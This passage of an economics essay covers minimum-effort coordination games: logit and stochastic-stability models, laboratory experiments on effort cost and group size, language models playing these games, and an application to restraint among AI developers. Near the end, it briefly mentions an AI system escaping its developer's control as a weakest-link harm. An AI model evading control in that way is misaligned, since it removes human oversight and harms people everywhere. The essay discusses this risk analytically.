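With linear costs of 5 cents per unit, every row would show 33% and 92%. Under squared costs, a finer scale makes each upward step much easier to justify, but a player in a group of fifteen still needs the other fourteen to be fairly reliable.

Yi made a similar calculation for the nine-player median game. With seven effort levels, a player should move up one level only if each of the others has a more than 39% chance of doing so. With 101 levels over the same range, the threshold is 17%. This helps explain why groups in the seven-level median game never left their first median, and why an experiment with 101 levels might turn out differently.

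The form of the cost function also limits what we can infer from a continuous model. When costs are linear, treating a seven-level scale as continuous leaves the incentive at each step unchanged, though it may change the number of logit equilibria. When costs are squared, the approximation changes the incentives themselves. Yi attributes the continuous model's poor predictions in the median games to this approximation. In the seven-level version, if players' initial beliefs match the first-round choices, the logit equilibrium approaches the observed final outcome in every treatment.

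### Players who ignore their own influence

The upward pull Yi found comes from each player's own influence on the group result. In a group of a thousand, this influence is so small that players may well ignore it. Yi therefore studied a variant in which everyone treats the group result as given and tries to match it. The value of a higher result, *a*, then doesn't affect choices, even though everyone would still prefer a higher result.

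Suppose the fourth-lowest of fifteen efforts sets the result, and everyone aims for 5 with errors equally likely in either direction. The fourth-lowest effort will usually be below 5. Players with correct beliefs would expect this and aim lower, but the fourth-lowest effort would then usually be below the new target too. As the noise vanishes, the equilibrium ends up at the lowest effort if the deciding rank is at least one place below the middle, and at the highest if it is at least one place above. The number of players matters only because it determines which rank is in the middle.

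The drift in Crawford's model has the same cause, but it stops when players' disagreements fade. In Yi's variant, players keep making errors at every level of noise, and their beliefs must already allow for these errors, so the equilibrium cannot settle at an intermediate point.

Yi left the minimum out of this variant because the assumption makes little sense there. A player who expects a minimum of 4 would have to keep expecting it even after choosing 1.

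Whether players in a large group take their own influence into account makes a difference only if that influence is large compared with their errors. Yi proved two results about this for ranks other than the lowest and highest, keeping the deciding rank at the same relative position as the group grows:

- If players' precision (λ = 1/μ) grows faster than their number, the logit equilibrium approaches the highest effort.
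- If their number grows faster than the square of their precision, it approaches the outcome for players who ignore their influence, which is the lowest effort for ranks below the median and the highest for ranks above it.

A meeting that starts when two-thirds of its members have arrived has a rank below the median. Under squared costs, a small committee of very careful people should start early, while a huge assembly of somewhat careless people should start late. Yi's (2006) *On the Convergence of Logit Equilibrium in Order Statistic Games* likewise found that the outcome can be inefficient if the number of players grows sufficiently faster than their precision. Neither result covers growth rates between the two conditions.

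### Mistakes that are equally likely

Another group of models assumes that players nearly always choose a best reply to recent play but very occasionally make a mistake. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analyzed a finite population in which such mistakes, or "mutations," can happen in every period. Peyton Young proposed a similar model in the same year.

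In the simplest version, each player has a small probability ε of making a mistake, which means picking an action at random. Because mistakes never stop, the population never settles permanently, but over a very long time it spends a definite share of the rounds in each state. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as ε approaches 0.

We find the stochastically stable state by counting the mistakes needed to move between equilibria. If one move takes a single mistake and the reverse move takes five, their probabilities are roughly proportional to ε and ε⁵, where ε is the probability of a mistake. When ε is small, the population therefore spends nearly all its time in the state that is harder to leave.

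In a minimum-effort game, one mistake is enough to lower the minimum, and the other players then follow. Raising it requires almost everyone to make an upward mistake at about the same time. Riechmann (2005), in *Dynamic Behavior in Minimum Effort Coordination Games*, proved that the lowest effort is stochastically stable for any number of players. If there are two effort levels and each player makes a mistake 10% of the time, Riechmann's formula implies that even a pair spends 97.5% of its rounds at low effort.

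The result for pairs depends on which choices players respond to. Riechmann's players match the previous minimum of the whole group, including their own choice, so a pair moves to higher effort only if both members err upward together. If each player responds only to the partner's last choice, and the two do not always revise at the same time, one mistake can move the pair in either direction, so the number of mistakes required favors neither effort level. With three or more players, low effort is selected under both rules.

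Robles (1997), in *Evolution and Long Run Equilibria in Coordination Games with Summary Statistic Payoff Technologies*, extended this kind of analysis to games in which some other statistic of the whole population's choices sets the payoffs. If the deciding effort is the *j*-th lowest of *n*, lowering it takes *j* mistakes and raising it takes *n* − *j* + 1. In a group of nine whose third-lowest effort decides, three mistakes lower it and seven raise it. The long-run outcome is the lowest effort if the deciding rank is below the median and the highest if it is above. If the median decides, a group of nine needs five mistakes to move in either direction, so every common effort remains possible.

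An effort cost of 0.01 leads to the same long-run outcome as one of 0.99, because the cost does not change the best reply to a known minimum.

The effort cost does matter if the population plays in random pairs. In the two-effort game, high effort is a player's best reply if more than a share *c* of potential partners choose it. Slightly more than a share *c* of the population must make mistakes to move play from low effort to high, and slightly more than a share 1 − *c* to move it from high to low. When *c* is below 1/2, the move to high effort takes fewer mistakes, so high effort is the long-run outcome. The theory therefore predicts a difference between random pairs and one large group, but none between a group of five and a group of fifty.

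The population may also take a very long time to reach the predicted long-run outcome. When 100 people are matched in random pairs and the effort cost is 1/4, moving from low to high effort takes about 25 mistakes at nearly the same time. If each person makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds, this will practically never happen, and the starting point matters far more than the long-run prediction.

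Group size does affect how long a good outcome lasts. Riechmann calculated the chance that a group in which everyone chooses 7 will still have a minimum of 7 in the next round. If each player has a 10% chance of making a mistake, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any of the seven effort levels, that chance is 84% for a pair and 24% for a group of sixteen. The outcome is then expected to last about six rounds in a pair and 1.3 rounds in a group of sixteen. These durations match the contrast between small and large groups better than stochastic stability does, and they are more relevant to an experiment that lasts ten rounds.

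All these counts assume that the group result is one of the efforts that players can choose. That is always true of the minimum, but an average can fall between two allowed efforts, so players must round it. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe (2004) report in *Equilibrium Selection in Supermodular Games with Mean Payoff Technologies* that Hansen and Kaarbøe had earlier shown that the rounding rule can make any of the equilibria the long-run outcome. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe themselves found that rounding stops mattering when the effort scale is fine enough. But they assumed that the continuous game has finitely many equilibria, which excludes games where every common effort is an equilibrium.

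### Mistakes that depend on their cost

People probably make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, compares three assumptions about this. When the noise is small, the probability of a mistake is roughly exp(−w/μ), where *w* measures how unlikely the mistake is. For a mistake that loses a payoff of *L*:

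- *w* is 1 if all mistakes are equally likely.
- *w* is *L* under the logit rule.
- *w* is L²/2 under the probit rule, which adds normally distributed errors to payoffs.

To compare equilibria, we add up *w* over the mistakes needed to move from one to the other, instead of just counting them. In the two-effort game with linear costs, suppose players revise their choices one at a time. Moving from low to high effort takes n − 1 mistakes that each lose *c*, after which the last player gains by joining the rest. Moving from high to low takes one mistake that loses 1 − c, after which everyone else gains by following. Under the logit rule, high effort is therefore the long-run outcome if

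(n − 1)c < 1 − c

This simplifies to cn < 1, the same condition as in the continuous logit equilibrium with vanishing noise. Under the probit rule, the condition is (n − 1)c² < (1 − c)². The table gives the effort cost below which high effort is the long-run outcome.

| Players | Equally likely mistakes | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Neither effort selected | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Never | 0.33 | 0.41 |
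| 5 | Never | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Never | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 15 | Never | 0.067 | 0.21 |

When the effort cost *c* is below 1/2, one large mistake can move a group away from high effort, while reaching high effort takes many smaller mistakes. High effort is therefore more stable when players avoid large mistakes more strongly. A group of fifteen with *c* = 0.15 settles at high effort under the probit rule and at low effort under the logit rule. Larger groups do worse under both rules, but the threshold between high and low effort depends heavily on how quickly mistakes become rarer as the payoff they lose increases.

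The same method shows how squared costs and the effort scale interact. When effort levels are *d* apart, moving up one level under the logit rule takes *n* − 1 mistakes that each cost b·d², and moving down takes one mistake that costs a·d. The highest effort is the long-run outcome if *n* is below 1 + a/(b·d). With the 1991 payoffs and whole-number efforts, only pairs meet this condition. Groups of up to 34 meet it when the steps are 0.06, and groups of up to 200 meet it when the steps are 0.01. As in Yi's result, any finite group reaches the highest effort if the scale is fine enough, although no fixed scale is fine enough for every group size.

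### How far the logit result extends

The logit rule leads to the state with the highest potential only under fairly strict conditions. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed in *The logit-response dynamics* (2010) that this can fail in games without an exact potential function. In later work, they describe the original result as knife-edge because it can also fail in games with such a function if several players revise at once.

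In the two-effort minimum game, simultaneous revision changes little. If everyone revises in every round, players who move up by mistake move back down before the last player joins them, so all *n* must make the mistake in the same round. For groups of three or more, the threshold for the effort cost falls from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* + 1), or from 0.067 to 0.063 for fifteen players.

Unequal stakes can matter much more. Suppose effort costs each of three players 30% of their gain from a higher minimum, so cn is 0.9. With equal stakes of 1, high effort is the long-run outcome, because moving up takes two mistakes that lose 0.6 in total, while moving down takes one that loses 0.7.

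If the stakes of two of the players are multiplied by ten, moving up requires mistakes by at least two players, with a combined loss of at least 0.3 + 3 = 3.3. Moving down still takes only one mistake by the player with the small stake, who loses 0.7. Low effort therefore becomes the long-run outcome. No player's ratio of cost to benefit has changed, so a rule based on cn alone would give the same prediction as before.

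Errors can also come from limited information. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, players observe a random sample of other people's choices and choose the best reply to it. In a two-player game where all samples are the same size and contain more than one choice, behavior settles on one of the two coordinated equilibria from almost any starting point. If some players have small samples and others have large ones, a mixture of the two actions can persist.

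Group size could matter when players rely on samples. Suppose nearly everyone in a large population chooses high effort, and each player treats the share of high choices in a sample as the true share. If a single low choice in the sample makes a player switch, low effort will spread. With an effort cost of 1/2, players must each sample at least 3 people to prevent this when they play in pairs, and at least 21 when they play in groups of fifteen.

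The following table compares the main combinations of assumptions. "Rare" errors are those in models where mistakes become vanishingly uncommon.

| Payoff | Errors | Deciding effort | Available efforts | Effect of more players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logit, fixed noise | Minimum | Continuous | Lower effort |
| Linear | Logit, vanishing noise | Minimum | Continuous | Switch from highest to lowest effort at n = 1/c |
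| Linear | Logit, low noise | Minimum | Two | High effort harder to reach from a doubtful start |
| Squared | Logit, fixed noise | Minimum | Continuous | Lower effort |
| Squared | Logit, vanishing noise | Any rank | Continuous | None for finite *n*: highest effort |
| Squared | Logit, vanishing noise, own influence ignored | Clearly below the median, except the minimum | Continuous | None: lowest effort |
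| Linear or squared | Rare, equally likely | Minimum | Finite number | None from three players up: lowest effort |
| Linear | Rare, logit | Minimum | Two | Switch from high to low effort at n = 1/c |
| Linear | Rare, probit | Minimum | Two | Switch from high to low effort at n = 1 + ((1 − c)/c)² |
| Squared | Rare, logit | Minimum | Steps of size *d* | Switch from highest to lowest effort at n = 1 + a/(b·d) |

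## Experimental tests of effort cost and group size

Experiments since 1991 support both main predictions of the noisy-choice theories, that effort falls when it costs more and when the group grows. The evidence on cost is cleaner because the main experiment on it changed the cost and little else, and subjects met a new random partner every round. Most experiments on group size have kept the same people together for ten rounds or more, so a small group may succeed partly because its members can set an example for one another.

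### Effort cost in random pairs

Goeree and Holt tested how pairs behave when the cost clearly favors high or low effort. They ran six ten-round sessions at the University of Virginia, each with ten economics undergraduates who had never played a coordination game in an experiment. Each subject chose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and earned the lower of the pair's efforts in cents, minus the cost of their own. The effort cost was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in the other three. After each round, subjects learned their partner's effort and their own earnings.

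The experimenters picked the unusual range to avoid round numbers such as 50 or 100, which might have attracted choices for reasons unrelated to the theory. They left numerical examples out of the instructions for the same reason.

Effort cost made no detectable difference at first. In round one, the average choice was near the middle of the range in every session, and the choices were not statistically distinguishable from an even spread between 110 and 170. By round five, choices in the two treatments had clearly diverged. In the last three rounds, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below 140.

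| Effort cost | Session averages, rounds 8–10 | Pooled average | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151, 166, 159 | 159 | 154 |
| 3/4 | 131, 112, 135 | 126 | 126 |

The two rows should not differ under theories in which players simply match the lowest effort they expect. If cost made no difference, all three low-cost sessions would finish above all three high-cost sessions only one time in twenty. That is the strongest result this test can give with six sessions.

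Goeree and Holt estimated the logit column's error parameter, μ = 7.4, from the last three rounds of these same sessions, so the column shows how well one parameter can fit two averages and is not a forecast. The model also roughly matches the spread of choices. It gives a standard deviation of 12 for both costs, while the data show 11 and 14. The reported standard error of 0.5 for μ is probably too small, because the estimate treats all decisions as independent, yet sessions with the same cost finished as much as 23 units apart.

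Ten rounds seem to have been enough for average effort to level off. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, it stopped moving toward the ends of the range after round six or seven.

### A forecast for groups of three

The harder test was to predict behavior in a different game while keeping μ at 7.4. Goeree and Holt ran two sessions, dividing twelve subjects into new random groups of three every round. The effort cost was 1/10 in one session and 1/2 in the other, so cn, the effort cost times the number of players, was 0.3 and 1.5. The model predicted final average efforts of 154 and 129.

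Both sessions started between 140 and 150 and moved in the predicted directions. The high-cost session ended close to 129. The low-cost session rose past its prediction and stayed at the top of the range after round seven. Crawford's learning model, in which disagreement eventually disappears, describes that session better than a logit equilibrium with lasting errors.

The averages are also weaker evidence for persistent errors than they appear. Suppose players make no errors but expect the others' efforts to be spread evenly over the range, as first-round choices roughly were. Raising effort then increases a player's expected payoff until the chance that all the others chose higher effort falls to *c*. This happens at a fraction 1 − c^(1/(n − 1)) of the way up the range. The next table compares this rule, which has no adjustable parameters, with the logit equilibrium.

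| Game | Observed final average | Logit, μ = 7.4 | Best reply to evenly spread efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, c = 1/4 | 159 | 154 | 155 |
| Pairs, c = 3/4 | 126 | 126 | 125 |
| Threes, c = 1/10 | Stuck at the top (170) | 154 | 151 |
| Threes, c = 1/2 | Close to 129 | 129 | 128 |

The two columns of predictions are nearly the same. The simpler rule fits the paths less well, because it implies an immediate jump, whereas the paths separate gradually over about five rounds.

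Goeree and Holt's four median-effort sessions separate the two ideas better. Each of three players received the group's median effort minus the cost of their own effort. The logit predictions were 150, 140 and 130 for costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The observed averages were 157 at the lowest cost, 136 and 138 in two sessions at the middle cost, and 113 at the highest. At a cost of 0.4, the best reply to evenly spread efforts is the lowest effort, but it beats the best high effort by only about one cent. Players who make errors of several cents should therefore choose both low and high efforts. About two-thirds of the final choices in the two sessions at this cost were within 10 units of either end of the range, whereas exact best replies would all be at the bottom.

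The design isolates the effect of cost in pairs but not the effect of group size. The only two three-person sessions each used a different cost, and neither cost was 1/4 or 3/4, so no two sessions differ in size alone. A direct test would also need many sessions, because the predicted effect of size is smaller than the variation between sessions. At a cost of 1/4, the model predicts an average effort of 154 in pairs and 145 in groups of three, a difference of nine, which is less than the gap between the highest and lowest of the three low-cost sessions.

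### Group size at a fixed cost

Other researchers have varied group size directly. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) pooled early results from experiments that used variants of the 1990 game, with efforts from 1 to 7. The table gives each group's minimum effort in the fifth round. The last column gives the average effort in a continuous logit equilibrium with an effort cost of 1/2, a noise parameter of 7.4 cents and a payoff of 20 cents per unit of the minimum effort.

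| Players | Groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 | Logit average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 1.8 |
| 8–9 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 1.7 |

*Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory* (Knez and Camerer, 1994) provides some of the data on groups of three and all the data on groups of six. *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) provides more data on pairs and groups of three. The largest drop is between two and three players. As Goeree and Holt describe it, Knez and Camerer's explanation is that two players only have to think about each other's beliefs, but when there is a third, everyone has to think about what the others believe about one another.

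Goeree and Holt offer a different reason. With a cost of 1/2, cn is exactly 1 in a pair and 1.5 in a group of three, so adding the third player moves cn above the logit model's dividing line. In the model, too, most of the fall comes between two and three players. If this is right, two is a critical number only because of the cost experimenters happened to choose. The session in which groups of three with a cost of 1/10 climbed to the top of the range supports this view, but it is only one session.

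The logit model predicts too little effort for fixed pairs and, in a more recent experiment, for fixed groups of three. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, had 297 people at the University of Birmingham play the 1990 payoff table, in pence, for ten rounds in fixed groups. There were 47 groups of three and 26 groups of six, each all male, all female or mixed. Gender made no significant difference, but size did in all three kinds of group.

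| | Groups of three | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 5.4–5.8 | 3.5–3.8 |
| Average minimum | 4.9–5.4 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Average earnings per round (pence) | 103–109 | 70–79 |

A player could guarantee 70 pence by choosing effort 1. Members of the mixed groups of six averaged 70.3 pence, so their extra effort earned them almost nothing more.

The continuous logit model cannot produce the result for groups of three. With a cost of 1/2, it predicts that a pair's average effort is exactly 4 at any noise level μ, and that a larger group's is lower. Groups of three averaged well above 5, and their effort held steady over time. Crawford's model also does not easily explain why their effort held steady. For the same amount of disagreement, it implies that effort in a group of three should drift down about two-thirds as fast as in a group of six, where effort did fall. Members of a group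 of three may still be able to teach one another by example, or they may agree sooner.

The average minimum for groups of three also differed between experiments, at about 5 in Birmingham and about 3 in Weber's pooled data. Groups near the boundary between success and failure may depend heavily on their members' first impressions.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2007), in *Evidence on learning in coordination*, held the payoff function constant and varied only the number of players and which effort in the group's ranking determined the outcome. Groups had five or seven members, who chose among 101 effort levels. With so many levels, a small increase in effort would barely reduce a player's payoff if the penalty grew with the square of the mismatch. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis list this experiment among those in which smaller groups chose higher effort.

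### A test without repeated play

*Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers* (Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of group sizes. It analyzed the choices of 718 pupils aged 9 to 18 in Austrian schools. Each pupil chose between low and high effort twice, once in a pair and once in a group of five, with the same payoffs. Nobody learned the result of one game before playing the other, and nearly all played with pupils from other schools, so they could not teach other players or build a reputation.

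Low effort always earned 8 points. High effort earned 9 or 13 if all the others also chose it, and 1 or 5 if anyone did not. Each version has an equivalent effort cost, the chance of success above which high effort is the better choice.

| High effort pays (success / failure) | Equivalent cost | High effort in pairs | High effort in fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 0.88 | 18% | 9% |
| 9 / 5 | 0.75 | 25% | 12% |
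| 13 / 1 | 0.58 | 52% | 14% |

Overall, 31% of pupils chose high effort in pairs and 11% did in groups of five. The paper describes high effort as risk-dominant, but under the definition used here, low effort is risk-dominant because all three equivalent costs are above 1/2.

Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues found no robust effect of group size on choices in the 9/5 version. Among these experiments, this result comes closest to a failed test, but it is weak evidence against the effect because the regressions control for what each pupil expected the others to do. Those expectations fell sharply with group size in the same version. If people in larger groups choose low effort because they expect less of the others, controlling for expectations removes part of the effect of group size.

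One weakness of the design is that the experimenters explained both games at the start, which may have encouraged pupils to treat the pair and the group of five differently. The order in which they played the two games made no difference.

### Large groups that start small

Weber tested whether a large group can succeed if it starts small. He used the payoffs from the 1990 game, minus 40 cents. Five control groups of twelve played for twelve rounds, and none coordinated on a minimum above 1.

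In the growth sessions, two people played for several rounds while ten others waited. The others joined at rounds announced in advance, until all twelve were playing. In one treatment, the newcomers had seen every earlier minimum, and everyone knew that they had. In the other, they had waited in a separate room and knew nothing of the group's history.

Several groups with informed newcomers coordinated at higher efforts, some on a minimum of 7. No group with uninformed newcomers had a minimum above 1.

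All these groups ended up playing the same game with the same number of people, so a theory with one equilibrium for each group size cannot explain why only some succeeded. Weber had extended Crawford's learning model to predict the difference. In his version, newcomers begin with their own guess, and only informed newcomers adjust it toward the last minimum. The arrival of uninformed newcomers also makes everyone less certain. The two-effort logit model has a stable high-effort equilibrium when noise is low, so it fits the results too.

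Public knowledge of the group's history seems to matter. In a 2017 replication by Yang and colleagues, subjects saw it on private screens instead of on a board at the front of the room, and effort was significantly lower than in the original.

Knez and Camerer found that combining two groups into a larger one "always hurt". Unless somebody raises their effort, the merged group's minimum can be no higher than the lower of the two original groups' minimums. A merger also brings in many people with a different history at once.

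### Changing the threshold

If players care about one another, the effective cost of effort falls. A player who puts weight α on the average payoff of the others and 1 − α on their own counts only (1 − α)·c of the cost of each unit of effort, but still values the minimum fully because everyone receives it. If all players do this, the dividing line moves from cn = 1 to (1 − α)·cn = 1.

With a cost of 3/4, a pair needs α above 1/3 for effort to approach the highest level as noise goes to zero. A group of fifteen with a cost of 1/2 would need α above 0.87, which would mean caring far more about the others than about oneself. This kind of concern for others should therefore help pairs much more than large groups.

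Chen and Chen (2011) tested the idea with 72 students at the University of Michigan. They divided the students into groups at random and let members of the same group chat while they worked out who had painted certain pictures. The students then played 50 rounds of Goeree and Holt's game in pairs at the high effort cost, with random partners from either their own group or the other. Effort was about 24 units higher with partners from the same group.

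A large replication project by Camerer and colleagues (2016) did not reproduce Chen and Chen's result. With 168 students in Singapore, the difference was 5 units and not significant. Subjects in the replication read the rules on their own screens, while Chen and Chen had also read them aloud. When later experimenters at the same university read the rules aloud, the difference was 27 units. At a second university in Singapore, it was about 10 with the rules read aloud and 8 without. Hearing the rules together may help because each person then knows what the others have heard, but the results from the second university suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

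In *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, Li (2023) had eighty students play in fixed pairs for ten rounds. They chose efforts from 40 to 60 in steps of 5, and each had an effort cost of either 0.65 or 0.15. In some sessions players knew their partner's cost, and in others they knew only that the two costs were equally likely.

The potential function depends on the sum of the players' costs, whether or not they know them, so private information should not change the effort a pair eventually settles on. Li's results roughly matched this prediction. Not knowing the partner's cost lowered first-round effort only when both players had the high cost, and by round ten there was no significant difference for any pairing. With so few pairs, this is not strong evidence that private information has no effect.

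The effect of the costs themselves was less clear. When costs were private, low-cost players ended with higher choices when their partner also had a low cost, as predicted. But pairs of high-cost players did not end with significantly lower choices than mixed pairs, although theory puts them on the other side of the dividing line. These high-cost pairs most often ended at 50, the middle of the range, instead of 40. Li also ran larger groups but did not analyze them because the order of treatments had strong effects.

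Experimenters have also changed incentives after a group has failed to coordinate. According to Li's review, Brandts and Cooper found that raising the value of the group minimum could lead failed groups to higher effort. Hamman and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing bonus worked only while it was in place. Talking helps small groups, but Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when members can communicate.

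A different remedy is to let people choose whom they play with. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* reports that this led to fully efficient coordination "irrespective of group size" and raised welfare by 40 to 60 percent. Size may still matter in the original game, where nobody can avoid a low-effort member. Larger groups may also struggle to create such rules. In a public goods game studied by Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), players could set up an institution to enforce cooperation, but they almost never succeeded once group size increased from four to eight or twelve.

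### Other explanations

Extreme caution cannot explain why effort rose when the cost was 1/4, or why few people in the large groups of 1990 began with the lowest effort. A player who looked only at the worst possible result would choose the lowest effort from the first round, at any positive cost and in any group. Fear of losses does not seem to matter much either. A player who chose 7 could lose 30 cents in Weber's game but could not lose money in the 1990 version, and Weber reports similar effects of group size with both payoff tables.

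Milder risk aversion may play a small part. The Austrian researchers had measured most of the pupils' risk aversion a year earlier. A pupil one standard deviation more risk-averse than another was about 4 percentage points less likely to choose high effort, and the estimate was only weakly significant. By comparison, the share choosing high effort differed by 20 percentage points between pairs and groups of five. In Li's experiment, an informal measure of risk attitudes had no visible relation to first-round effort.

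People may also reason poorly about how small doubts add up. In the Austrian groups of five, 20% of pupils expected all four others to choose high effort. Given what pupils actually chose, the chance of all four doing so was below one in a thousand in every version of the game. The pupils were young and playing for the first time, but the error is large, and quantal response equilibrium excludes it by assuming that players have correct beliefs.

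This mistake makes large groups look safer than they are. It could explain why many subjects in the 1990 experiments started high and then met a minimum far below what they expected. By itself, it would weaken the effect of group size in the first round, so it helps explain the timing of the collapse more than its cause. A limited-reasoning model in which subjects respond to evenly spread efforts does not fit the data, because it implies a first choice of about 1.3 on the 1–7 scale in a group of fifteen with an effort cost of 1/2, whereas most subjects chose 5 or more.

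Initial pessimism fits some of the evidence, since the pupils expected less of larger groups before any experience of them. But the cost effect in Goeree and Holt's pairs appeared only after round one, and the large groups in the 1990 study started no lower than the random pairs. Pessimistic first beliefs can therefore add to the effect of group size without being necessary for it.

The strongest alternative explanation for results from fixed groups is repeated play, which lets members teach by example, as the fixed pairs of 1990 seem to have done. People should be more willing to give up earnings to set an example when many rounds remain. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* describes an experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) in which groups played for 10, 30 or 90 rounds. Only one group in six reached the best outcome with ten rounds, compared with five in six in longer games. Neither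 the logit equilibrium nor Crawford's drift predicts that more rounds will raise effort.

Part of the gap between pairs and larger groups in Weber's table therefore probably comes from differences in how easily members can teach one another. The Austrian result suggests that group size still has a substantial effect without the motive to teach, at least for young people choosing between two effort levels. An experiment with adults that varied only group size, with a continuous effort scale and new random groups every round, would test the logit model more directly.

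### Language-model players

Researchers have begun to give the same games to language models. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models (2025)* reports that the models tended to choose efficient effort levels consistently in minimum-effort games and scored much higher than people. The paper suggests that this is because their choices vary less. The models tested include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

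Low variation in players' choices would help a large group coordinate, if the variation stayed low at that size. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows (2026)* uses a more demanding version of the game, with ten players, efforts from 0 to 10 and a payoff of twice the minimum effort minus one's own. The effort cost is 1/2, so cn is 5, and the continuous logit equilibrium would approach zero effort as the noise vanished. The paper lists zero as the Nash equilibrium, although any effort level from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium if all players choose it. Its instructions also warn the models that high-effort players lose out if anyone chooses low effort. This warning could change how the models play, and Goeree and Holt took care to avoid suggestive statements in their own instructions.

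Results from other group tasks are mixed. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied a game in which players must submit numbers that add up to a hidden target, without communicating. People's choices became more stable with experience, while language models often failed to improve and kept changing their numbers too much. A group whose members keep changing their choices would also do badly in a minimum-effort game, since each change is another chance for someone to fall below the rest.

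*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale (2024)* measured how long groups of models took to reach a consensus. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the time rose steeply as the group approached a critical size, which tended to be larger for more capable models. But a few dissenters cannot spoil the result for everyone in a consensus task, so these critical sizes may have little relevance to a game whose outcome depends on the lowest choice.

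None of these four experiments varies the number of language models in a minimum-effort game while holding the effort cost fixed. Such a comparison should include groups of copies of one model and groups of different models, because copies may tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Different models' errors would be closer to independent, as the theories assume.

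## Whether restraint among AI developers is a minimum-effort game

Subjects in the experiments could read their payoffs from a table, but nobody has such a table for AI developers. The theory of minimum-effort games applies to them only if safety depends mainly on the least restrained developer and each developer prefers to hold back when all the others do. Both conditions are plausible for some dangers from AI and doubtful for others. Most formal models of AI races also predict more danger with more competitors, but mainly because competition changes developers' incentives, not because small errors compound.

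### Translating the game

Restraint means a developer's costly choice to delay, limit or more thoroughly check the development of a model. It takes the place of effort. The other quantities translate as follows:

- **Effort cost (c)** is what a developer gives up for one more unit of restraint, divided by what it would gain if the whole group's minimum rose by one unit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list testing, research on social effects, revenue from products a company decides not to build, and the possible loss of a first-mover advantage.
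- **Group size (n)** is the number of developers that could each cause the harm alone. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, counts laboratories, universities, states and open-source communities together, but admits that one payoff model may not fit them all. If only the most capable models are dangerous, *n* is the few developers at the frontier, and it grows as their capabilities spread.
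- **Error** is anything that leaves a developer less restrained than the others expected. Askell and colleagues mention companies that underinvest in safety without foreseeing the consequences, and companies that are overconfident about their own systems. Pressure from investors that outsiders cannot see would have the same effect.

Rivalry between developers is harder to fit into a minimum-effort game. A player who exceeds the minimum in that game wastes only the extra effort, but a developer that holds back while a rival races may also lose its place in the market.

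Suppose that avoiding a disaster is worth *V* to each developer and that a single racing developer is sure to cause one. Restraint costs *k*. A restrained developer loses a further *L* if a rival races, and a developer that races alone gains *A*. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that all the others hold back is greater than

(k + L) / (V − A + L)

If *L* and *A* are zero, the required chance is k/V, the ordinary effort cost. With V = 10 and k = 2, that is 20%. It rises to 50% if *L* and *A* are both 3, and to 100% when *A* reaches 8. Above 8, restraint is not worthwhile however much developers trust each other. Mild rivalry therefore acts like a higher effort cost, but strong rivalry turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

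### Weakest-link, summed and best-shot harms

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied how individual contributions combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that the contributions add up, and Hirshleifer pointed out two other cases. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available to everyone is the smallest contribution, as when a dyke around an island is only as good as its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the amount available to everyone is the largest contribution.

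AI restraint probably includes all three. The clearest weakest-link harm would come from a system that escapes its developer's control and does damage everywhere, because other developers' care with their own systems would not undo the damage.

The pressure to hurry is closer to a sum of all developers' choices than to a minimum. Each early release gives rivals a little more reason to cut testing, and each developer that waits relieves some of that pressure. Askell and colleagues also discuss "structural risks" from the use of AI across society, such as job losses, military conflict and threats to political institutions. Many developers contribute to these risks, so one developer's lapse makes them somewhat worse but does not cancel the others' restraint.

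Small errors do not compound when the total harm is the sum of the harms each developer causes. If each unit of restraint is worth the same to a developer whatever the others do, it does not need to guess their choices. Larger groups can still do worse for a different reason, which Dasdan describes as a result from Thomas Schelling's work. If a developer gains a fixed amount by defecting and bears only about 1/*n* of the harm, where *n* is the number of developers, its incentive to defect grows with *n*.

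Some defenses, such as a repair for a widely shared security flaw or a better method of detecting dangerous behavior in models, follow the best-shot rule because one developer can supply them for everyone. Extra developers then make success more likely, as extra people do in the volunteer's dilemma. But a detection method protects people from a careless developer only if that developer uses it. Getting every developer to adopt the method may therefore be a weakest-link problem, even though inventing it is a best-shot problem.

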